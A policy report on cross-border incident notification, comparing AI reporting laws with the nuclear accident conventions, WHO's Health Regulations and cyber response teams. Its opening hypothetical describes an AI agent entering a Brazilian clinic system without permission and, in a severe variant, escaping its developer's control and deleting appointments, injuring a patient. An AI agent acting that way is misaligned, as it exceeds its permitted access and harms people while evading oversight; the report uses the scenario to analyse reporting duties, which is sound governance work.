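In a hypothetical case, a large Californian developer learns from its logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that one of its agents entered a public system in Brazil during an internal test. The system manages appointments at public clinics. The agent read some configuration files, changed nothing and has since stopped running. The developer offers its models in New York and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice.

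The developer has no duty to report to California, because the agent neither hurt anyone nor deceived the developer. It has no duty to report under New York's law either. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems does not apply, since the event took place outside the EU and involved an internal test. The Chinese rules do not apply because the developer offers no service in China and the network is Brazilian.

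If the Code of Practice covers this internal test and the intrusion counts as a serious cyber security breach, the developer must tell the AI Office in Brussels by Saturday 6 February. The AI Office would then be the first government body to hear about the intrusion in Brazil. It could warn Brazil but would have no obligation to do so.

Now suppose the agent escaped the developer's control and deleted appointments, a patient was injured after missing treatment, and the agent is still active. This is a critical safety incident in both states. The developer must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February and to California by 16 February. It must also inform the AI Office under the Code if the injury is serious.

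If lives are at imminent risk, both states also require the developer to tell an "appropriate" authority, such as a police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", within 24 hours. A Brazilian agency would fit that description well, since the people in danger are in Brazil, and no other rule comes closer to requiring anyone to tell Brazil. But neither law names foreign authorities, and the developer could argue that calling an American police force was enough. The 24-hour rule also covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it would not apply if the agent had endangered patients without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer.

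So nobody has to tell Brazil in the mild case, and it is doubtful that anybody has to in the severe one. Brazilian law may impose its own duties, particularly if the agent read personal data, but Brazil can hardly enforce them until it knows about the intrusion.

If staff at the clinics' agency suspected an AI agent, they could try to report it themselves. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for both developers and the public. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. If an employee of the developer called the Brazilian government, they would be taking a risk, because the whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to foreign governments.

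The developer can still call Brazil itself, and should, but whether it would do so quickly depends on its own plans. In a late-2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no public information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for communicating with government agencies.

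### Developers' objections

Of developers' three main complaints about reporting duties, duplicate reporting is the easiest to document. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), objects that New York has created "another unique state standard". In the severe Brazilian case, the developer would have to report one event to three governments, with different deadlines.

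But the final New York law that Wiley criticises shares key definitions with California's, which may make it easier to comply in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, but sending a copy is little work. The EU also narrows the reporting duty for some high-risk systems whose providers already report under equivalent EU laws. None of these provisions lets a developer use a report to one country to meet another country's requirements. A common format, which the OECD is working on, would help more with reporting to several countries.

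President Trump wants to solve the problem by overriding state AI laws. He signed an executive order to that end a week before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls both state laws prime targets for a federal challenge, but Zhang and colleagues argue that such laws generally stand unless Congress passes an act to displace them. If Congress did so without creating a federal reporting duty, developers would have less paperwork, but the United States would have few AI incident reports to share.

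Developers also worry about liability. As in the Australian debate, they fear that a report could lead to prosecution, and it could also help injured people sue. The Code of Practice addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. New York's law gives private individuals no new right to sue, and large developers can still argue that somebody else caused the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as the governor's attempt to soften liability for companies that report.

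These protections are modest, since none of them stops an authority from using what it learns. The penalties for not reporting are also modest. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue, and a lawsuit could easily cost more. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet, which is a good argument for stronger protection for prompt reports and higher fines for late ones.

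The remaining complaint is that early reports spread errors and secrets. Engineers may need days to find out what an agent did, and a leaked report of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. The rules deal reasonably well with errors, since the EU accepts incomplete first reports and both states let developers amend theirs.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticise the AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and giving it to a regulator in confidence. Publication can expose trade secrets to competitors, but a confidential report goes only to officials with a legal duty to protect it. This distinction is a convincing answer to concerns about secrecy when a report goes to one regulator, but less so when it goes to 30 governments, because each additional recipient could leak it. The sensible response is to send the affected country a short notification without technical secrets,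 and to share the full report only with governments that have agreed to protect it.

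## Nuclear accidents: the 1986 notification and assistance conventions

A state whose nuclear accident may send radiation across a border has a legal duty to warn the countries at risk. The duty comes from a treaty that governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. They adopted a second treaty, on emergency assistance, at the same time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, runs the system used to carry out both treaties.

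### From Chernobyl to two treaties

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned nobody abroad. On Monday morning a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away, and the staff at first suspected their own plant. Readings from elsewhere in Scandinavia and the wind direction then pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet television announced the accident at about nine that evening, some 68 hours after the explosion. Other governments could have used that time to keep cattle off contaminated grass.

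The silence embarrassed the Soviet Union, and on 14 May its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system of prompt warning. The drafters could draw on guidelines for mutual emergency help that the IAEA had written before the accident. The preamble to the second treaty mentions these guidelines (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Government experts finished drafts of both treaties in about four weeks that summer.

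The notification convention needed only three states to enter into force. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway committed themselves on 26 September 1986, the day it opened for signature (United Nations, 1986), and it took effect a month later. The assistance convention followed in February 1987. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined the assistance convention as recently as 2025, according to *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. An AI treaty could set a similarly low threshold, but it would achieve little until the countries where the main developers work had joined.

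### What a state must report, and to whom

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) defines which accidents the convention covers. Radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape, in a release that has crossed or could cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The article covers reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities, transport and storage, and radioisotopes used in medicine, industry and farming or to power spacecraft. It also applies to private companies' accidents, but the state with jurisdiction over the company has the duty to notify.

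The notification convention sets no numerical threshold for "significance", so the state where the accident happened has to judge whether its release qualifies. This saves time because nobody has to measure anything before sending a warning, but it also gives a reluctant government an excuse not to send one.

Once an accident qualifies, the state must act in two stages:

- It must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the release may physically affect, either directly or through the IAEA. This notification gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location.
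- It must then "promptly" send whatever it knows about the facility, the cause, the likely course of events, the material released, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective measures it has taken or planned. It must keep updating this information.

The second message only has to include the data "then available", so missing facts don't justify delaying it. The IAEA must immediately pass the notification on to its members, the treaty's parties and any other state at risk. If an affected state asks questions, the notifying state must answer promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

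The convention requires states to give notice "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours, unlike New York's 72-hour rule for AI developers. It also has no penalties. A state that believes another has broken the rules can ask for talks and, after a year, for arbitration or a ruling by the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of arbitration and the court's jurisdiction when it joins.

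The notification convention does not mention military accidents. Its list of covered facilities and activities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which is broad enough to cover a reactor in a submarine, but the list does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 says that states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would do so for accidents with their weapons. This compromise let them join without a legal duty to disclose military secrets. Governments that want to keep military AI out of a protocol might accept a similar clause, but it would let them stay silent about the incidents that a rival could most easily mistake for an attack.

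### How a state asks for help and who pays

Under the assistance convention, a state can ask any other party, or the IAEA, for help with a nuclear emergency, even one that began in another country. The requesting state specifies what it needs, and the state it asks must promptly reply whether it can help and on what terms, but is not obliged to help. To save time, states tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend, and at what price.

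The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory, while the assisting party's own leader supervises its staff and equipment. The assisting party may provide help for free, but otherwise the requesting state pays, even if the accident was someone else's fault. When deciding whether to charge, the assisting party must consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries, but neither requires it to waive payment.

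The requesting state must also give helpers immunity from arrest and lawsuits for what they do on duty. It must handle other people's claims against them and compensate them for injuries, except where somebody caused the harm through wilful misconduct. States can opt out of these clauses, as Algeria did, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the emergency.

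Much of this would suit AI incidents, because the protections cover people acting for the helping state, who could include a developer's engineers. Without such terms, a developer's lawyers might spend the first day of an emergency negotiating liability and access to trade secrets.

### Contact points, websites and exercises

Every party to the conventions must name a contact point that is always available. The IAEA keeps a directory of these contact points and staffs its own, the Incident and Emergency Centre. States post notifications and updates on a restricted website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). According to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), member states communicated 35 events through it in the year to June 2025. So states use the system in ordinary times, although the figure doesn't show how many events they didn't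 report.

The agency also runs a shared database of radiation measurements, to which 54 states contribute. Through its Response and Assistance Network (RANET), states offer specialist teams and equipment. A joint plan divides the work among international organisations so that they don't duplicate or contradict one another. For example, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) says it is responsible for surveying the protective measures that governments adopt outside the country where the accident happened.

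The IAEA held 13 exercises in the year to June 2025. Some were narrow, such as one in February 2025 in which participants from 28 countries practised informing the public. The largest type, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years. The latest, on 24 and 25 June 2025, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

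The organisers added complications to the reactor accident, including a cyber threat, a physical security problem and a simulated social media service on which officials had to respond to the public. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures with each other. Romania simulated a request for assistance, and field teams from eight countries came to measure radiation on the ground and from the air.

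In its closing statement, the IAEA said the exercise "demonstrated the strength of international cooperation" and stressed timely information, accurate assessment and effective public communication. It gave no response times and named no failures, so the statement is weak evidence that the system would work in a real emergency. Participants also knew the dates, because the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* had invited states to register for them. An announced exercise cannot show whether anybody would read a message at 2.42 in the morning, when OpenAI's email reached Services Australia. This is one reason the IAEA tests its emergency communication channels separately.

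Exercises can produce more specific results. In the previous ConvEx-3, which the United Arab Emirates hosted in 2021, 112 laboratories around the world returned rapid analyses of radiation data, according to the IAEA. This tested whether they could report quickly as well as measure. A comparable AI exercise could give several developers a sample of suspicious network traffic and record how long each takes to search its logs.

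### The INES severity scale and Fukushima

The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. Each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Experts rated some of the examples below retrospectively.

| Level | Name | What it typically means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deviation | No safety significance | Routine faults |
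| 1 | Anomaly | A person receives slightly more than the public's annual dose limit, or a minor safety fault occurs | Loss of a weak radioactive source |
| 2 | Incident | A worker exceeds the annual limit, or safety systems fail significantly without actual consequences | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 3 | Serious incident | A worker receives over ten times the annual limit, or a plant comes close to an accident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
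| 4 | Accident with local consequences | A small release, or at least one death from radiation | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | A limited release that calls for some protective measures, or severe damage to a reactor core | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | A significant release that is likely to call for protective measures | Mayak, Soviet Union, 1957 |
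| 7 | Major accident | A major release with widespread effects on health and the environment | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and how many safety layers remain. Because remaining safety layers count, a near miss can reach level 3 even if nobody receives any radiation. Most AI reporting laws now in force have no equivalent criterion, since they apply only after actual harm occurs.

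The country where an event happens chooses the rating, and the IAEA publishes it. An earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling to the reactors at Fukushima on 11 March 2011, and the Japanese regulator announced a level 4 rating on 12 March. It raised the rating to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7 on 12 April. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, weeks before the level 7 rating.

The rating rose partly because the level 5 ratings applied to individual reactors, while the level 7 rating applied to the whole site. The regulator also needed an estimate of the total release, which engineers facing damaged instruments and a power cut could not have produced in the first two days. Its April estimate was equivalent to about 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). Several tens of thousands are enough for level 7.

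Other governments acted before Japan raised its official rating of the Fukushima accident. France's nuclear regulator said on 15 March 2011 that the accident was at level 6. A day later the United States advised its citizens within 80 km of the plant to leave, although Japan had evacuated only a 20 km zone. The low official rating probably damaged trust in the Japanese government more than it weakened the international warning, because Japan had informed the IAEA of the emergency on the first day.

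An AI severity scale would be as hard to apply early on as the nuclear one, because a developer may not yet know how many systems an agent has entered. A protocol should therefore never make notification wait for a severity rating. Officials could publish a provisional range, such as "level 3 to 6", and say what evidence would change it. At Fukushima, a range would have worked better than the single rating that officials kept raising.

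### The ruthenium-106 cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe found traces of ruthenium-106 in the air. It is a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally, so somebody had released it. The French radiation safety institute (IRSN) began investigating on 3 October, according to its *Detection of ruthenium 106 in the air* (2017). The IAEA asked states for measurements, and Russia and Ukraine were among those that supplied them (IRSN 2023). By 13 October the agency had shared the results with member states through USIE, its system for exchanging emergency information, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

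That part of the system worked well, but no country said it was the source of the ruthenium. *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, from the French nuclear regulator ASN, noted that no state had informed the IAEA that it was the origin, "as required by the 1986 convention".

Scientists used the measurements and weather data to trace the source to an area between the Volga and the Urals. On 20 November the Russian weather service published readings from a station near Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. One was 986 times the usual background level, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). The next day Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, denied any incident at its facilities. Russia's nuclear regulator then found no violations there, according to The Moscow Times' *Amid Radiation Scare, Russian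 Atomic Agency Finds ‘No Violations’* (2017).

A Russian institute set up an international scientific commission, which met in January and April 2018 and reached no joint conclusion about the source. European regulators asked whether outsiders could take measurements on site but did not get a positive answer, according to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group's page *2017*. Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia* describes later research that traced the cloud towards Mayak and suggested that it came from a failed attempt to make radioactive material for a neutrino experiment in Italy. The evidence that the cloud came from that region is strong, the evidence for Mayak itself is good but circumstantial, and the neutrino explanation is more speculative.

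A breach of the convention by the source country is less certain than the French regulator's wording suggests. The regulator found no health risk in France, so if Russia had accepted that the release was its own, it could have argued that the cloud had no "radiological safety significance" for another state. The counter-argument is that the convention also covers releases that "may" become significant, and a plant manager in the first hours could not know where the wind would take the material or how diluted it would be. That reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because a duty to notify that depends on the final measurements cannot provide early warning. However, the vague threshold makes a breach hard to prove.

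The convention gave the IAEA no power to inspect the suspected site or to name a culprit. The agency's exercises had not prepared it for this kind of case either. In June 2017, about three months before the cloud appeared, it had planned a ConvEx-3 exercise with 82 member states, according to PreventionWeb's *IAEA and Hungary to conduct international exercise to test global response*. The exercise simulated an accident at a power plant whose host country was cooperating. An AI exercise should include a round in which the responsible government or developer denies everything.

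Contact points can also fail to reply without intending to conceal anything. After military attacks on Iran in early 2026, the IAEA's emergency centre tried to contact the country's nuclear regulator but had received no reply when the IAEA (2026) reported to its board in March. Monitoring in neighbouring countries had found no rise in radiation, which gave their governments some reassurance.

### Which features would carry over to AI

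That reassurance depended on outsiders being able to measure radiation. Sweden could detect Chernobyl without Soviet help, and in 2017 the French regulator could rule out a reactor accident because the air contained no other artificial radioactive substances. An AI agent leaves less distinctive traces, as Hugging Face found when it could not tell whose agents had attacked it. An AI protocol therefore can't count on neighbours to expose a government or company that stays silent. It would need other checks, such as a duty to keep and search logs, access for independent investigators and protection for whistleblowers who contact a foreign government.

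Nuclear plants also stay in one place, so officials can draw evacuation zones around them and identify which neighbours to warn. An AI agent can enter a system in any connected country within seconds. This difference matters less for the legal duty to notify, because the notification convention already covers moving hazards such as nuclear shipments and nuclear-powered spacecraft. It places the duty on the state with jurisdiction over the activity, and an AI treaty could likewise place it on the developer's home state. Identifying whom to warn would be harder, so that state might have to notify the central directory first and let the central body alert everyone.

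Nuclear notification also benefits from licensing. A nuclear operator normally needs the state's permission to run a plant, and a regulator inspects the plant and can order it to shut down. The government therefore has a good chance of learning about an accident and some control over what happens next. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the intrusion, so a treaty duty on the US government to notify "forthwith" would have achieved nothing during that time. To keep an international promise to warn one another, states would first need domestic laws that make developers monitor their agents and report incidents quickly.

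Several features do not depend on these nuclear conditions. A central office can keep a directory of contact points for any kind of emergency and test whether they answer at night. The two-stage message, the duty to forward warnings, the list of experts available for loan, and the agreed terms on costs, secrecy and immunity would all work for AI with little change. INES would need more adaptation, because its upper levels are based largely on physical quantities, and there is no unit like the becquerel for the damage an AI agent can do.

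## Disease outbreaks: the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about any event on their territory that may become an international health emergency. The current version dates from 2005, took effect in June 2007 and binds almost every country. Unlike the nuclear notification convention, the Regulations set deadlines in hours and give officials a written test for deciding what to report. They also let WHO act on information from sources other than the government concerned.

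### From a clinic to Geneva

Clinic or district staff who notice more illness or death than usual must immediately report what they know. Regional officials check the report and, if the event looks urgent, send it to the national authorities. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, the national authorities then have 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 hours to notify WHO if it qualifies. WHO should therefore hear of a qualifying event within 72 hours of the report reaching the national level. This limit does not cover earlier delays, such as when a clinic fails to recognise the disease.

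The message goes through a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all hours. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), each country must keep the office's contact details up to date and confirm them every year, and WHO shares them with all other countries. An AI directory would need the same yearly check, because an out-of-date address could delay a warning as much as Services Australia's unread mailbox did.

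The notification should include case numbers, laboratory results and the source of the risk where possible. PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, points out that the duty to notify applies whether the cause is biological, chemical, radioactive or unknown. If an event also concerns another international organisation, such as the IAEA, WHO must alert that organisation immediately. An AI protocol could borrow this clause for incidents that are also cyber attacks or disease outbreaks, so that a government would not have to work out which body to call first.

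### The four questions of Annex 2

Annex 2 of the Regulations sets out which events countries must report. They must always report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. This list inspired one of the criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose for AI incidents. For any other event of possible international concern, officials answer four questions, and the country must report the event if at least two answers are yes. Officials must always apply these questions to some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola.

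On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus. The table applies the four questions to this outbreak. The facts come from WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) and, for the earlier outbreaks, from allAfrica's *What Is the Bundibugyo Virus Disease?* (2026).

| Question | Evidence by 16 May 2026 | Answer |
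|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | 80 suspected deaths in one province; at least four health workers had died | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Only two earlier outbreaks of this virus, in 2007 and 2012; unusual clusters of deaths in several areas | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, among travellers from the DRC | Yes |
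| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | WHO advised all countries against such restrictions the next day | Probably yes |

Congolese officials could have stopped their assessment once they knew that the outbreak was serious and unusual. They arguably did not need the laboratory result. Before it arrived, local reports described four health workers dying within four days, according to WHO Africa (2026). A cluster like that is serious and unusual whatever caused it. An AI protocol could work the same way, so that a strange failure across several hospital networks would justify notification before anyone had proved that an AI agent was responsible.

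### How consistently officials apply the test

The questions contain words such as "serious" and "significant" but no numbers. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, by Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, reports a 2009 survey of how officials interpret them. The researchers sent descriptions of ten invented events to 193 focal points and received 142 replies. Seven experts judged the same events, and the researchers treated a verdict as settled when at least five agreed.

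The experts considered five events notifiable and four not notifiable. They split on an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, an animal disease that rarely infects people. A median of 82 per cent of focal points agreed with the experts on the five notifiable events, compared with a median of 51 per cent on the four others, about the level expected by chance. Focal points would therefore have reported most of the notifiable events, but would also have sent WHO many unnecessary notifications.

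Officials agreed when common sense was enough to decide, for instance on whether heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue cases, because Annex 2 sets no threshold for how large a rise has to be. The question about international spread was especially difficult and accounted for half of the ten judgements on which focal points were most divided. Some officials also had little practice with Annex 2, which 18 per cent had not used in the previous year.

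Sixty-four per cent of focal points broke the two-"yes" rule at least once. If they had always followed it, they would have reported more events that the experts considered unimportant, but not significantly more of the important ones. An AI protocol could accept a similar rate of false alarms, because ignoring a real emergency usually does more harm than checking a harmless event. But it would need staff to do the checking, and defining terms more clearly, as Haustein and colleagues advise, would reduce the staff's workload.

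Reporting was easy in the survey because the events were fictional, the replies were anonymous, and no country's exports were at stake. A WHO audit from about the same time found that in practice focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Haustein and colleagues thought Annex 2 was unlikely to be the reason. If officials can recognise an emergency in a survey but WHO still learns of real ones from other sources, probably either the information reaches the officials late or their governments are reluctant to pass it on.

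### The weeks before anyone knew

Late detection caused most of the known delay in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa*, by Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew, quotes a WHO specialist who said the virus had circulated for "a couple of months" before a laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on 15 May. The first confirmed death was on 20 April, 25 days before the identification. On 5 May a single gathering, possibly a funeral, spread the virus to many people. The timeline was still changing, as two days before that account, WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026) had reported that the first known patient fell ill on 24 April.

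Health workers had tested for Ebola, but their tests were designed for a more common species of the virus and gave false negatives. The symptoms also resemble those of malaria, and fighting and poor travel conditions can delay the shipment of samples to specialised laboratories. A developer could make a similar mistake if it searched its logs only for kinds of misbehaviour it had seen before. A negative result would then falsely reassure people while the AI agent continued to misbehave.

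The DRC declared the outbreak the same day the laboratory identified the virus, and WHO declared an international emergency two days later. By 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The late start contributed to this toll, as did war in the region and the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment for the virus. A shorter notification deadline would have saved at most a day or two, while a suitable test in local laboratories might have saved weeks. For AI incidents, the comparable investment would be in monitoring AI agents.

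### Why governments stay silent

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists, exports and air links within days, while much of the benefit goes to other countries, which gain time to prepare. The government therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence, which is always incomplete early in an outbreak. Annex 2's question about trade restrictions makes this conflict worse, because a government that expects its neighbours to close their borders has more legal reason to notify but also more to lose financially by doing so.

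The Regulations try to change this calculation in four ways:

- **Confidentiality.** WHO generally may not share a notification with all other countries until it declares an emergency or another listed condition applies. It can use the information to check the event and offer help.
- **Unofficial sources.** WHO may use reports from sources other than the government and ask the government to verify them. It must also offer to help assess the event. If the government refuses the offer and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.
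- **Limits on overreaction.** The Regulations aim to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. A country that suffers from another's restrictions can ask for talks about the scientific reasons for them.
- **Help.** WHO can offer experts, supplies and money. By 20 May it had approved $3.9 million from its emergency fund for the Ebola response, according to WHO (2026).

Confidentiality reduces the harm a state risks by notifying early, but it delays the warning to neighbours. The nuclear convention instead requires the IAEA to forward a notification immediately. For AI incidents, the nuclear rule seems better when an agent is still active and may reach other countries. Confidentiality would suit a near miss that is already over, particularly if publicity would expose an unrepaired flaw.

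The use of unofficial sources is probably the strongest of the four measures, because governments gain less by staying silent. Infected travellers also make an outbreak hard to hide. Uganda confirmed its two imported cases on 15 and 16 May, so WHO would have had reason to question the DRC even if the Congolese government had said nothing. In October a patient who had travelled from the DRC through Uganda died in Kenya, and WHO learned of that case too (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026).

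AI agents are harder to trace, but victims, researchers and journalists sometimes report attacks before the developer does. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach in July 2026, an international body with WHO's right to request verification could have asked governments to question the developers in their countries.

WHO has less power over travel and trade restrictions. Its Ebola statement advised countries not to close their borders, saying such measures come from fear and "have no basis in science". It also warned that closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings, where officials can't screen them. Governments can ignore this advice. The Regulations don't penalise them for doing so, or fine them for hiding an outbreak. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, publicly thanked the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness", but praise does little to make up for the trade a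 country may lose by reporting an outbreak.

Governments that report AI incidents could face a similar penalty if other countries responded by banning the developer's models. Unlike closing borders, which WHO argues makes an outbreak worse, cutting off a model can contain an incident, so some bans would be justified. An AI protocol should therefore allow some restrictions, but it could ask governments to limit them to the affected model, explain their evidence and set a review date.

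### Declaring an international emergency

WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, risk spreading disease to other countries, and require a coordinated international response. The 2026 Ebola outbreak met all three conditions. WHO noted that 8 of the first 13 samples tested positive, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than the official count.

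Before making the decision, the Director-General must consult the country where the event is happening. If he and the country agree that it is an emergency, he asks a committee of experts for its views on what countries should do. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The country can present its case, and the committee should include at least one expert it has nominated. But the country can't postpone the meeting to prepare its case, and it can't veto the decision.

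In the Ebola outbreak, Tedros consulted both countries' health ministers and declared the emergency early on Sunday 17 May. No Director-General had previously declared one before convening a committee. The experts met on 19 May and agreed with him. Giving the decision to one official has a considerable advantage, because that person can act on a weekend. Neither the G7 nor the G20 could count on doing the same in an AI emergency unless its members had delegated the decision beforehand.

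The declaration lets WHO share confidential information more widely and leads to temporary recommendations on matters such as testing, travel and treating patients. These expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. On 27 November, more than six months after the declaration, WHO (2026) was still updating its recommendations for the Ebola outbreak. Automatic expiry would also suit emergency restrictions on an AI model, since governments would have to show that the danger still existed before extending them.

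### The 2024 amendments and the US rejection

COVID-19 increased dissatisfaction with the Regulations and WHO's handling of outbreaks. Governments negotiated amendments, disagreeing over money, fair access to medical products and compliance. They adopted the amendments at the World Health Assembly on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025.

The amended Annex 2 names clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause" among the events that governments must assess using the four questions. This covers the first sign of a disease like COVID-19, which came to light as a cluster of pneumonia cases without a known cause. The previous wording already covered events of unknown cause, so the amendment makes the duty clearer but adds little to it. Officials still have to recognise that several patients in different hospitals belong to one event, and the notification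 deadline still starts only after they have assessed it.

Other amendments replace "may" with "should". A government that lacks the information to complete the Annex 2 test should now keep WHO informed anyway, and WHO should share information about a serious risk when a government refuses its help. Neither change creates a strict obligation, but both make it harder to justify withholding information.

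The most visible addition is the "pandemic emergency", a level above the ordinary international emergency. The disease must meet four conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of causing it.
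4. It requires rapid and fair international action that involves the whole of government and society.

In May, Tedros and the expert committee both concluded that the Ebola outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, rating the risk as high in the region but low worldwide. Because all four conditions must apply, even a very deadly outbreak would not qualify if it were likely to stay in one country. The amended articles generally treat the two levels alike, so the higher one works mainly as a stronger warning. Unlike a single category, two levels should help officials and the public tell a regional emergency from a global one.

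The amendments also address the causes of weak reporting. They create a financial mechanism to help poorer countries pay for surveillance and response. They also create a committee of all member countries, which will meet at least every two years to support implementation. The committee must work in a "non-punitive" way, which may encourage governments to admit weaknesses but gives it little leverage over a government that repeatedly conceals outbreaks.

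The United States rejected the amendments, so they do not apply to it. A change to the Regulations normally binds every country that does not reject it in time, so WHO does not have to wait for nearly 200 governments to ratify each change. However, countries can end up with different rules. Some had already rejected amendments from 2022, and WHO (2024) told governments that their deadline for rejecting the new set depended on whether they had done so. An AI protocol would need frequent updates and could use the same procedure, but its contact points and deadlines should probably stay the same across countries.

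The United States has also withdrawn from WHO. WKYU reported concerns that the withdrawal and cuts to American health agencies had weakened the US role in the Ebola response. Even so, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had about 25 staff in the DRC, said it was sending more experts at the Congolese government's request. It could arrange that help directly with the DRC, but only after the Congolese authorities knew they had an outbreak.

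## Cyber incidents: response teams, contact lists and the CrowdStrike outage

Cyber security specialists have helped one another across borders since the late 1980s, mostly without a treaty. The EU and the United Nations have since added formal arrangements. Both the informal cooperation and the formal arrangements matter for AI, because a break-in by an AI agent looks at first like any other, and the same people may get the first call.

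### Response teams and personal trust

A computer emergency response team (CERT) handles security incidents for a country or an organisation. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Two years later, several teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members, including teams from governments and large technology companies.

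A team that wants to join FIRST needs existing members to vouch for it. Membership mainly gives an analyst somebody to call in another country, and some reason to believe that this person is competent and discreet. It does not oblige anyone to share information or help. An analyst who sees an attack coming from a foreign network can, on the first day of the incident, send the technical details to the team there and ask it to get the machines disconnected, without either team having to involve a foreign ministry.

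Tonga's national response team, which dates from 2016, belongs to a network of Pacific responders who know one another personally. After attackers hit Tonga's health system in 2025, these relationships brought help quickly, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming who was responsible. Tonga's delegate described these events in July 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, but gave no response times, so it is hard to judge how quick the help was.

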